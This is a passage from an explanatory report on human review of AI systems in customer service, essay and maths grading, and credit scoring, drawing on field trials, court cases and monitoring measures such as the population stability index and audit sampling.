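With the AI assistant, the weakest fifth of agents gained 0.81 rating points, while the strongest fifth lost 0.28. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their ratings in the previous four weeks. Agents at the bottom have often just had bad luck, so some of the recovery would have happened anyway. Comparing agents of the same rank with and without the assistant should remove this effect. But 0.81 points is a surprisingly large gain from a tool that only helps with the start of a chat, so some of the effect of luck may remain.

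The strongest agents' customers also came back slightly more often. When these agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly later in the conversation. The problem is probably real, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small loss of quality among the best agents in a very different business with an older model.

The trial also provides a rough test of whether agents can tell good drafts from bad ones. The researchers checked whether the assistant's diagnosis matched the problem the agent recorded at the end of the chat:

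| | Used when the diagnosis matched | Used when it did not match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest fifth of agents | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Strongest fifth of agents | 19.7% | 15.5% |

The weakest agents rejected 63% of the suggestions that did not match and 60% of those that did. Rejecting a good draft does less harm than overriding a correct loan decision, because the agent can write the same thing herself. Using a bad draft is more serious, and both groups were nearly as likely to use a suggestion that did not match as one that did. They took between six and eight seconds on average to decide, which leaves little time to open the order.

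When agents relied on the assistant, customers also sent fewer photographs. Ni and colleagues count this as less work for the customer, but in a dispute about a broken parcel, a photograph may be the customer's only evidence.

### A handover, step by step

Suppose an AI has refused to refund a customer for a broken parcel because the courier recorded a normal delivery. A human agent takes over only if something triggers a handover, such as the customer asking for a person, the AI's confidence falling below a threshold, or monitoring software detecting that the customer is losing patience. Salesforce's system can also offer a person after a set time without a solution, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*.

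The agent then needs the conversation and the evidence, including the customer's photograph, the courier's record and anything the AI has promised or done. A summary saves reading time. But an AI that misunderstood the customer will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, so the agent should have the original messages too.

A human agent must know who the customer is before paying out money or changing an account. Some systems verify the customer first and pass the result to the agent. The customer is then not checked twice, but the agent has to rely on the system's check. The company could have the agent repeat the check only before risky actions.

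The agent also needs the authority to change the outcome. On Taobao, company rules fix what agents may offer, and the AI assistant did not change those rules. Ni and colleagues suggest that this is one reason repeat contact did not fall. If the rules treat the courier's record as final, the agent can refuse more politely but cannot change the decision. According to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*, California's food delivery law regulates the outcome directly by requiring a platform to refund a missing order unless it can show that the customer was responsible or has evidence of fraud.

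Finally, the customer has to wait for a free agent. AB 1609 will set large companies a target of 15 minutes for this wait. Some customers never reach the queue. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes how PayPal's AI assistant responded to Amy Pollick after hackers emptied her account. It told her that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it made the same offer again. This happened four times, and nobody joined the chat.

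Pollick also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no answer. She spent two weeks trying to recover $125. After Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted the company, it called her, apologised and returned the money. Elliott does not say in his column whether the software failed or no agent was available, and one case cannot show how common the problem is.

A rule that New York City proposed in October 2026 would make such failures easier to find. Businesses would have to record whether customers were offered a transfer in each automated conversation, whether they accepted and what happened next, and keep those records for three years, PYMNTS reports. In Pollick's case, the records would show that the customer accepted a transfer four times and was never transferred.

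### Handing over on Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied handovers in another randomised trial on Taobao. In August 2024, 302 workers got an AI that could settle standard problems by itself, while 345 others worked without it. Each worker with the AI supervised its chats while serving other customers, and could take over at any time. Monitoring software also passed chats to the worker when it detected an unhappy customer or a problem beyond the AI's abilities.

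The AI was meant for only about 6% of chats. In those, the average duration fell by about 15% and the average rating by 0.41 points. The share of customers who came back within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day. So the AI may have left slightly more problems unsolved, but the evidence is not firm.

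The AI finished only 35% of its chats alone. The table compares each outcome with similar chats that a person handled from the start:

| Who finished the chat, and why | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| A worker, after the software found the problem too hard for the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
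| A worker who stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| A worker, after the software detected an unhappy customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

(The study estimates durations on a logarithmic scale and reads them directly as percentages, which gives −65% for the first row. The table converts them.)

Technical handovers worked well. They took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if they had spoken to a person throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude from the other rows that workers should step in before customers become upset. This advice seems sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the harm done by late handovers because the researchers could match chats by type of problem and customer history, but not by whether the customer would get angry. Angry customers probably give worse ratings and come back more often whoever serves them.

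Chats that the AI finished alone have the opposite bias. They were presumably easier than average, yet their ratings fell by 0.86 points. Since these customers did not come back more often, Wang and colleagues suspect that the customers disliked how the AI communicated. They may also have disliked its answers but not thought it worth coming back.

The researchers also argue that workers gave up on upset customers. After taking over such a chat, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and did less to seek information or propose solutions. A difference of about one message is weak evidence that they gave up. Pay may be part of the explanation, because workers earned a quality bonus on chats they handled themselves but apparently only a flat rate for those the AI started.

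Ratings for those other chats rose by 0.09 points, and workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contact. A company could instead employ full-time supervisors for the AI's chats. They might notice trouble earlier, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers, and the other chats would lose the extra attention. The trial did not test this arrangement or approval limits for refunds.

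### Wrong advice and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Handover to a human agent cannot help a customer who does not know that the chatbot's answer is wrong. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could travel first and apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within a week and did not get the reduction.

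Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and an employee estimated the reduced fare. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply for it. The employee had no reason to correct advice that neither of them knew was wrong.

Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

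The linked page did not protect the airline from liability either, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. A company therefore cannot count on avoiding liability by linking to the right answer. But the decision does not bind courts, and Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them. A company that produces its terms might still succeed with that defence.

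The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. An employee had admitted a year earlier that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon. Refunding the fare difference then would have avoided the case. An occasional award of this size costs a large company much less than employing more agents, so liability alone gives it little reason to check its chatbot's advice.

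### Why closed conversations are a poor measure

Companies often judge an AI system by the share of conversations it closes without a human agent. This measures how much work the agents avoided, but it counts customers who gave up as successes. PayPal would have counted Pollick's chat as a success unless its records treated her case differently. Suppliers' pricing can make this problem worse. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human agent finishes. That seems fair to the buyer, but it gives the supplier a reason to make human agents harder to reach.

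The invented figures below compare two systems:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Closed without a person | 800 | 600 |
| – problem solved | 480 | 520 |
| – customer gave up | 200 | 50 |
| – customer left with a wrong answer | 120 | 30 |
| Handed to an agent | 200 | 400 |
| – problem solved | 160 | 350 |
| **Share closed without a person** | **80%** | **60%** |
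| **Share of problems solved** | **64%** | **87%** |

System B sends 200 more customers to agents than System A but solves 230 more problems. If each handover costs €5, the extra handovers would cost €1,000, or about €4.35 for each additional problem solved. A manager who looked only at closed conversations would choose System A.

To know how many problems it has solved, the company has to verify the results, for example by checking that a refund reached the customer's card. Repeat contacts are easier to measure but miss many unsolved problems. If half of the customers who gave up return within a week, System A gets 100 repeat contacts from them and System B gets 25. Neither figure includes customers who received wrong answers, because they don't yet know they have a problem. Repeat contacts also include some customers who come back to dispute a correct refusal.

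Complaints are informative only if complaining is easy, and customers rated only about one in six Taobao chats. Ratings can also change when results don't. On Taobao, AI drafts raised ratings without reducing repeat contact, while letting the AI finish chats alone lowered ratings without increasing repeat contact. To find wrong advice, someone has to compare a sample of conversations with the company's policy.

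The experience of the payments company Klarna shows how hard it is to judge an AI customer service system from its early figures. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, so its figures covered more than the number of closed chats. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality and that the company was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the AI and added human agents. It did not publish figures showing how far quality had fallen or for which customers.

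### Customers who most need a person

Customers who struggle with the company's language, have a disability or need help urgently may depend most on a good handover to a person, but the evidence about them is weak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of a draft of the bill, warns that being unable to reach a person is especially harmful in urgent or sensitive matters, such as healthcare and disputed debts. It cites an Ipsos paper in which 85% of respondents said they usually needed a person to solve their problem. That figure reflects the opinions of customers in general and does not show which customers failed to get help.

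The committee cites a figure that only 29% of businesses had successfully introduced multilingual chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI assistance improved agents' English, especially that of agents outside the United States. This may make their replies easier to follow, but they did not test whether customers with limited English got better results.

A handover can also exclude people if it offers only one channel. A deaf customer cannot use a phone call-back, and someone who cannot type easily may need one. The April 2026 draft of AB 1609 would have let customers choose between text, email and phone. Handover triggers can also treat customers unequally. Software that looks for frustration may miss a customer who writes politely in her second language, so she would wait longer than someone who swears. This risk is plausible, but none of the three field studies tested it.

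None of these studies measures whether handover makes outcomes fairer, either. They report results by agents' skill and experience, but not by customers' language, disability or urgency.

None of the three measures whether handover makes service safer, either. They record speed, ratings, resolution and repeat contact. If a thief persuaded an agent to change the email address on someone else's account, the case could be recorded as a quick chat with a good rating and no repeat contact. To measure safety, a company would have to count wrongful payments and account changes in the cases a person handled and in similar cases the AI handled alone, then compare the two.

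## Human markers and AI in grading

No later event shows whether an essay's mark was right, so a school can only compare the AI's mark with marks given by people, who also disagree with each other. The harm from a wrong AI mark depends on when a person reads the work and whose mark counts.

### Four ways to share the marking

Suppose an essay deserves 5 out of 6, but a model gives it 3 because the student argues in an unusual way.

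When the AI is the second marker, an examiner marks the essay without seeing the model's mark. If she gives it 5 and the model's mark is too far from hers, a senior examiner reads the essay and decides. Smaller differences usually aren't sent to a senior examiner. If the model gives 4, for example, and the board averages marks that are one apart, the student gets 4.5.

If the AI marks first and people reread only a share of the essays, an essay keeps the AI's mark unless an examiner rereads it. The examiner's mark then normally replaces the AI's without a third opinion. The SURE method and Texas's scoring of state tests both work this way.

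When an AI drafts a mark for a teacher to approve, the teacher settles any disagreement. In the system described in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), for example, a human grader's mark always takes precedence. But a teacher can only disagree with the AI if she forms her own view of the student's work, and she may have seen the AI's mark before she starts reading.

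When the AI only checks human marks, an examiner's 5 stands even if the model gives the same answer a 3, but the difference is a reason for her or a colleague to look again. The model can waste the examiner's time this way, but it cannot lower a mark by itself. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) tested models on 70 handwritten exams and recommends using them in this role, as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies.

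An examiner who marks an essay before seeing the model's mark cannot anchor on that mark. However, a school where one teacher marks each essay saves no time by adding an AI second marker or an AI check. An exam board that already pays two people to mark each essay can save almost half of the marking work by replacing one of them with AI.

### How closely models match examiners

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that appeared by August 2025. Most studies measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa or a correlation, and it typically fell between 0.30 and 0.80. Kappas ranged from −0.10, which is worse than chance, to 0.97. The lowest came from Google's old Bard model when it had only a description of the rubric. Adding sample essays raised its kappa to 0.32.

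The researchers did not calculate an average, because the studies used different measures and some published only their best result. The most common model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Newer models still differ from human markers when grading essays. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six models, the newest of which were GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, on 5,269 essays by school pupils and learners of English. They used the models as most teachers would, with a rubric but no training on marked essays, and found relatively weak agreement with human markers.

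The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 761 psychology essays from three universities. The researchers tried different prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the best prompt for each model. The models put 63% of the Cambridge essays in the same degree class as the examiners did, 53% of those from Nottingham and 35% of those from Manchester Metropolitan.

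Some of the disagreement between human markers and AI comes from the AI's leniency. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a GPT grader told to be harsh gave Estonian school-leaving essays an average of 18.2 points out of 27, while the human average was 13.95. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a similar tendency in ChatGPT's marks for 50 bioscience essays. An exam board can correct for leniency by subtracting a few points from every mark, but this doesn't help if the model ranks the essays wrongly.

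Agreement is much closer on short mathematics answers, where a rubric can specify each step and the final result.

### What average agreement hides

A model can agree with examiners on most answers just by giving the most common mark, as the earlier RoBERTa example showed, but it will then be wrong about every exceptional student.

The models in the Cambridge study had a milder form of this fault. On average, they scored essays that examiners had marked at 75, well inside the top degree class, several points too low, and essays marked at 50 several points too high. They agreed with the examiners most often around the upper 50s and low 60s, where many of the marks fell. The researchers suspect that agreement was highest for Cambridge because its students' marks varied least. A university with a wider range of students could therefore get much worse results from the same model.

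Checking several models' marks against one another would not have helped much, because the models' marks were closer to each other than to the examiners'.

Models also make other errors when the writing is unusual. Mathew and colleagues found that models were more generous than people to short or underdeveloped essays, and harsher on longer ones with minor grammar or spelling errors. The Cambridge researchers found that models gave too much credit for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. The two studies used different kinds of writing, so both results may be right, but a school cannot assume it knows whether a model will mark its own students' work too generously or too harshly.

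Models may also give higher marks to text like their own. In the Estonian study, the GPT grader gave full marks to 19 of 20 essays written by GPT-4.1. The two human graders gave full marks only nine times between them across 764 student essays, and never to the same essay. The machine-written essays may have been very good, but a teacher who uses such a grader for homework could end up rewarding students who have a model write it.

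A teacher cannot find these errors by checking whether the model's comments support its mark. Mathew and colleagues found that the comments and marks generally agree, with higher scores for essays that got more praise and lower scores for those that got more criticism. So an unfairly low mark will probably come with a list of faults that seems to justify it.

### Second-language writers and other groups

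A model might mark first-language writers 0.2 points lower than examiners do, and second-language writers 0.6 points lower. If one student in ten is a second-language writer, the average difference across all students is only 0.24 points.

Second-language writers wrote the essays in 31 of the 65 studies in the synthesis, and first-language writers in 22. But most of the research on second-language writers measures how closely models' scores match examiners' scores, which cannot show whether the models treat these writers worse than others.

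*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) measured how well models identify a second-language writer's relative strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4.1 often did better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses in language and content, but human raters did better at finding strengths. Two raters together outperformed every model on average, although it took three to outperform them in judging how logical the essay was. A school that replaced its second rater with a model might therefore give these students more accurate criticism but miss more of what they do well.

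The larger test of differences in marks between groups comes from ETS, an American testing organisation. According to FutureEd, ETS researchers had the model behind ChatGPT mark more than 13,000 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, and it penalised Asian American students more than other groups. ETS did this only as research and used none of the scores. Many Asian American students grew up speaking English, so the result does not show how the model treats second-language writers. As with English learners' science answers, the test also takes the human marks as the standard, and those may be biased too.

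AI comments can also differ between groups of students. Education Week (2026) describes a study in which Mei Tan and Lena Phalen had AI models write feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays. The feedback changed depending on what the models were told about the student's race and gender. A teacher who approves one draft comment at a time would not notice this, because she never sees what the model would have written if the same essay had come from a different student. Removing students' details before the model reads the essay is a better safeguard, though the writing may still give clues.

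### Handwritten mathematics in Brussels

In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to draft marks for ten-minute tests in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The six tests together could add at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

Staff first wrote a full solution and a grading key that gave points for each step. They scanned the answer sheets, and software cropped out the answers so that the model never received a name or student number. Staff checked by hand that the software had read the student numbers correctly. The model then marked each answer out of ten, five times, and the highest of the five marks became the provisional one. A person then saw the student's answer, all five marks, the model's reasons and, if the marks varied, a warning. That person either accepted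 the provisional mark or changed it.

The grading key needed the most work. An early version gave four points for "factoring correctly" in a question about limits, and the model awarded them for any factorisation on the page, even an irrelevant one.

To test the method, six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers, some with the model's help and some without. The results without help are the best test of the model, because those graders had not seen its marks. Marks typically differed by one point out of ten, both between two graders and between a grader and the model.

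Agreement between two unassisted people, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across six questions. Agreement between the model and people who had seen its marks ranged from 0.50 to 0.91, and on several questions it was higher than between the two people. The model's figures may overstate its performance, since people may have adjusted their marks towards the model's. The 0.50, however, understates how well the model graded, because the graders had applied a step that was missing from the grading key.

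About 3% of the comparisons between a person and the model showed differences larger than any between two people. These cases justify having a person check the marks. But the study had no independent set of correct marks, so it can't give an error rate before and after review. Graders departed from the model in a few extreme cases, but the study doesn't show how many smaller errors they accepted.

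Reviewing only doubtful answers would have saved more time, but Vanhoyweghen and colleagues could not find a level of disagreement among the five marks that reliably separated errors from harmless variation. People therefore had to check every answer, and the time saved was modest. Marking took about 23% less time with the model's help (plausible range 1% to 41%), though the paper's introduction gives 16%. The comparison does not include the time staff spent refining the grading keys.

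*Pensieve Grader* (2025), which describes a commercial-style platform for grading handwritten science and mathematics, reports a 65% saving in grading time. It also reports 95.4% agreement with instructors, but only for answers that the system graded with high confidence.

Taking the highest of five marks protects students from marks that are too low, but it makes the remaining errors more likely to be marks that are too high, which appeals rarely reveal. Using the median would have matched the graders slightly better on most questions.

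### TC-MAG and Singapore primary school mathematics

Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, built a system called TC-MAG that splits marking into the steps they had watched teachers take. One copy of a language model selects the relevant marking guidelines, and another writes a rubric. Two more mark the answer separately. If they differ on any criterion, even when their totals match, a fifth decides between them. A sixth labels the result as high or low confidence.

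The researchers tested it on 2,000 typed answers from Singapore primary school pupils, using OpenAI's o3 model. The table shows how often the marks were exactly right, compared with those of teachers who marked the same answers as part of their normal work:

| Question worth | TC-MAG right | Teachers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mark | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| 2 marks | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| 3 marks | 86.4% | 83.8% |
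| 4 marks | 84.0% | 72.2% |

These figures are for the AI alone, with no human review. Its lead is statistically clear only on the three- and four-mark questions. On the four-mark questions, teachers gave some credit to 60% of the answers that deserved none. According to the paper, this may be because they were applying the rubric differently. If they were rewarding sensible working that the official guidelines ignore, some of the AI's advantage comes from following those guidelines more closely.

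The test set also contained equal numbers of answers at each mark, which a normal class would not produce. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, the education company that funded the study and owns the data.

Splitting tasks helped less than the choice of model. On questions worth two to four marks, o3 reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.924 when it simply reasoned before marking, and 0.936 with TC-MAG. The older GPT-4o reached only 0.811 with TC-MAG. The largest source of TC-MAG's errors, at 37%, was a rubric that did not fit the question, for example because the solution had more steps than marks. Both markers then work from the same faulty rubric, so they may agree on the wrong mark.

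To study human review, the researchers gave 14 teachers 32 answers each. For each answer, a teacher could mark it herself or look at the AI's mark and then keep or change it. She saw either a step-by-step explanation or a summary. When teachers looked, this is how often they changed the mark:

| Explanation | AI's stated confidence | Wrong marks changed | Right marks changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
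| Step by step | High | 57% | 5% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% |

The teachers could tell wrong marks from right ones, but they left roughly a third or more of the wrong ones unchanged. The step-by-step explanation made them trust the marks more, whether the marks were right or wrong. One teacher said that since the AI was using the correct rubric, its mark "should be correct".

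Uma and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of marks after review, but it can be estimated from their figures in the first row of the table, assuming that teachers who changed a wrong mark always corrected it. Among 1,000 four-mark answers, the AI makes 160 errors. Teachers would correct 91 of these and add 42, reducing the total to 111. Among 1,000 one-mark answers, the AI makes only 16 errors. Teachers would correct 9 and add 49, raising the total to 56.

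On this estimate, a school should have teachers review the four-mark answers and leave most one-mark answers to the AI. The numbers are rough, because the 14 teachers all worked for the company. They also saw far more wrong marks than they would in normal use, and teachers who expect errors probably look harder for them.

### Correcting an AI mark or moving towards it

The largest experiment on this question involved 1,339 teachers in Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed them identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

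Silicon Canals describes an example in which a student got four of five parts right and should have received 8 points, but was given 5. Teachers could see everything they needed to work out the correct mark. The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from a fair one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

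Only the label varied, so it must have caused the difference. The effect is moderate. If teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark ended up one point too low on average, those who thought an AI had given it would have ended up 1.22 points too low. Both groups were revising a mark they had already seen, so the 22% difference measures extra deference to AI and excludes any anchoring they shared.

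*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment, compares teachers who see no suggested mark with teachers who see an AI's mark, with or without a reason for it.

The Brussels results support the same conclusion. When graders saw the model's marks, most of their marks moved closer to the model's and to each other's, but the average difference hardly changed because a few large disagreements remained. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues regard this as a sign of anchoring, and also as a benefit because it makes marking more consistent, but it is a benefit only when the model is right. If the model takes two points off every answer that uses an unfamiliar method, graders who move towards its marks will agree with each other more but treat those students worse.

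Teachers therefore correct many of the AI's errors, particularly large ones, and drift towards its mark on the rest. A school can measure this drift by having some answers marked by people who have not seen the AI's marks, as the Brussels team did.

### England, Texas and Massachusetts

The model that standardised exam grades in England in 2020 started from the grades that a school's earlier students had achieved in the subject, adjusted them for the current students' previous exam results, and assigned them in the order in which teachers had ranked the class. It did not assess any student's work. A brilliant student at a school that rarely got top grades was therefore unlikely to get one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to favour private schools.

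Students and schools exposed the problem when A-level results came out on 13 August. Ofqual already knew from tests on the 2019 results that the model would often miss a student's exact grade. Routine human checks did not catch the individual injustices because head teachers had signed off the predicted grades and rankings before the model ran, and nobody compared each final grade with the student's work afterwards.

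Four days later the government let students have their teachers' grades if these were higher. But the teachers' grades were too generous. About 38% of A-level entries received an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before.

Texas has used hybrid scoring for written answers in its state tests since December 2023. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that a machine marks the answers first and people rescore about a quarter of them, including those the machine scored with low confidence and those with unusual features such as slang. No person reads the remaining answers unless someone requests it.

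The routine checks had missed the scores that were raised when Dallas asked for rescoring in 2025. But the published figures do not show how many of the answers a human had already read, so it is unclear whether the original scores came from a machine that was wrongly confident or a person who marked harshly. Uma and colleagues cite a quadratic weighted kappa of up to 0.92 between human markers on Texas writing tasks in 2024, which is high but still allows many one-point differences.

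In summer 2025, teachers at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, read their pupils' essays alongside the preliminary scores and noticed that some of the scores made no sense. The district told the state. Cognia, the testing contractor, traced the problem to a temporary technical fault in its AI scoring. The fault affected about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays, in 145 districts, according to NBC10 Boston. Cognia rescored them before the final results were released.

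People were already rereading about one in ten machine-scored essays, but they had not found the fault before the preliminary scores went out. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores. But 140 errors among 75,000 rereadings would lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice for anyone watching only the average. Reviewers might have found the fault if they had been required to investigate every very large difference between the human and machine scores. The Lowell teachers had the further advantage of knowing what these children could write.

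### Is a student owed a teacher's own judgment?

Students in the Cambridge study's discussions often said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work, and both staff and students described human marking as part of a "social contract". An accurate mark would not answer this complaint, because a student who spends three weeks on an essay has written it for a reader, and if only software reads it, nobody has considered what she had to say.

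Teachers also learn from marking. In *What Students Gain When Teachers — Not AI — Grade Students' Work*, Allgood and Aniefuna (2026) draw on Allgood's time as a seventh-grade English teacher, when she used assessment to adapt her lessons to individual pupils. A teacher who sees only the marks, even if they are accurate, knows which pupils are struggling but may not know why.

The case for AI marking is strongest when the alternative is slow feedback or none. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites a 2025 study of students learning to write mathematical proofs, in which those who could use an automatic grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without it. The software only identified which part of the rubric a student had missed and displayed a comment that people had written in advance.

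AI grading can be consistent and still unfair. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports very small average differences between AI and instructors' marks, and points out that people get tired and have favourites while a model applies the same approach every time. That matters to a student whose essay is the sixtieth in the pile. But the Cambridge researchers found that models gave similar marks when the test was repeated and still undervalued the best essays, so the same students could be marked unfairly every year.

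Schools can sometimes use human markers and AI together. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants at an American university. The AI suggested comments on the students' drafts, and the assistants could use, edit or ignore them. The system left the final comment and score boxes empty so that assistants could not send feedback just by clicking through.

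Students who received this feedback wrote clearly better revisions than those whose assistants worked without suggestions. The improvement would move an average student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. The two groups did not differ significantly on a later test of how much economics they had learned. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments about whether an essay met the rubric, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judgments were right or the assistants were too trusting.

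How much human marking a student can reasonably expect depends on the work. For weekly exercises, AI feedback the same evening is probably worth more than the teacher's own mark two weeks later, as long as the teacher reads enough of the work to know what to teach next. The teacher should read a long course essay even if a model could predict the mark, because much of the essay's purpose is the exchange with a reader.

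State exam boards use examiners who don't know the candidates so that favouritism cannot affect the result. A candidate therefore can't expect her own teacher to mark her work, but she can expect the board to have someone who can explain her mark and correct it. One of the teachers who tested TC-MAG valued its step-by-step record because, if a parent appealed, she could show where each mark came from instead of marking the answer again.

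## Monitoring, appeals and the use of corrections

Once a system is in use, analysts check whether its decisions are still good by tracking incoming cases, the system's scores, outcomes, reviewers' overrides and complaints, and comparing all of these between groups. Cases and scores are available the same day, but outcomes take longer. A customer who got the wrong answer may come back within a week, but a wrong essay mark may never be discovered.

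Defaults are slow to appear. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next 12 months. The lender has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default. Even then, 100 customers are too few to judge the model. If eight default, the model may still be accurate, because with a true risk of 5%, eight or more would default by chance about one time in eight.

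### The population stability index

Lenders don't want to wait a year to discover a problem, so they check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build the model. The usual measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides applicants into score bands and compares the share in each band now ("actual") with the share when the lender built the model ("expected"):

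index = sum over all bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In this invented example, applicants have shifted towards the riskiest band:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low scores (riskiest) | 20% | 30% | 0.0405 |
| Middle scores | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High scores (safest) | 30% | 20% | 0.0405 |
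| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.081** |

Under a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The lender in the example would therefore take no action. But if 10% of the applicants in the riskiest band default, 4% in the middle band and 1% in the safest, the expected default rate for all applicants has risen by about a fifth, from 4.3% to 5.2%.

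The index is also very sensitive to small bands. If 7% of all applicants move from a band that held 50% into one that held 1%, the index is about 0.16, although fewer people have moved than in the table. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small band can dominate the index and cause false alarms. If a band was empty when the lender built the model and now contains someone, the index is infinite.

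*An Information-Theoretic Framework* proposes replacing the rules of thumb with a statistical test that controls the rate of false alarms. This would help a small lender, whose index can fluctuate by chance. But with enough applicants, a test also detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that if the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, the change is highly significant on a standard test. A large lender therefore still has to decide how big a change must be to matter.

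### Why a stable index does not prove accuracy

The index compares current applicants with earlier ones and does not use repayment data. If interest rates rise and people with the same incomes and credit histories find it harder to pay, the share of applicants in each band can stay the same while defaults double. Customer service has the same problem. When a shop shortens its returns period, customers send the same mix of messages, but many of the answers the system learned are now wrong.

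Changes can also cancel each other out. If applicants now have higher incomes but more debt, their scores may barely move. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore recommend checking each characteristic in the model as well as the final score.

An unstable index doesn't prove that a model is inaccurate. Suppose a model treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk, and a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign. Every record then shows an extra enquiry, so applicants look riskier although their finances haven't changed. An analyst has to find out why the index moved before anyone retrains the model.

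American bank regulators revised their guidance on this kind of monitoring in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and considering whether to adjust or redevelop the model when its performance deviates meaningfully from expectations. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. It excludes generative AI, so it would cover a credit score but not a chatbot that discusses the loan. The regulators withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

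### Audit samples

To measure how often a system is wrong, someone has to check cases drawn at random from all its decisions, including those it made with high confidence. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 cases with no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An analyst who finds no errors in 300 random cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

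The upper limit on the error rate after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. If the analyst finds three errors in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

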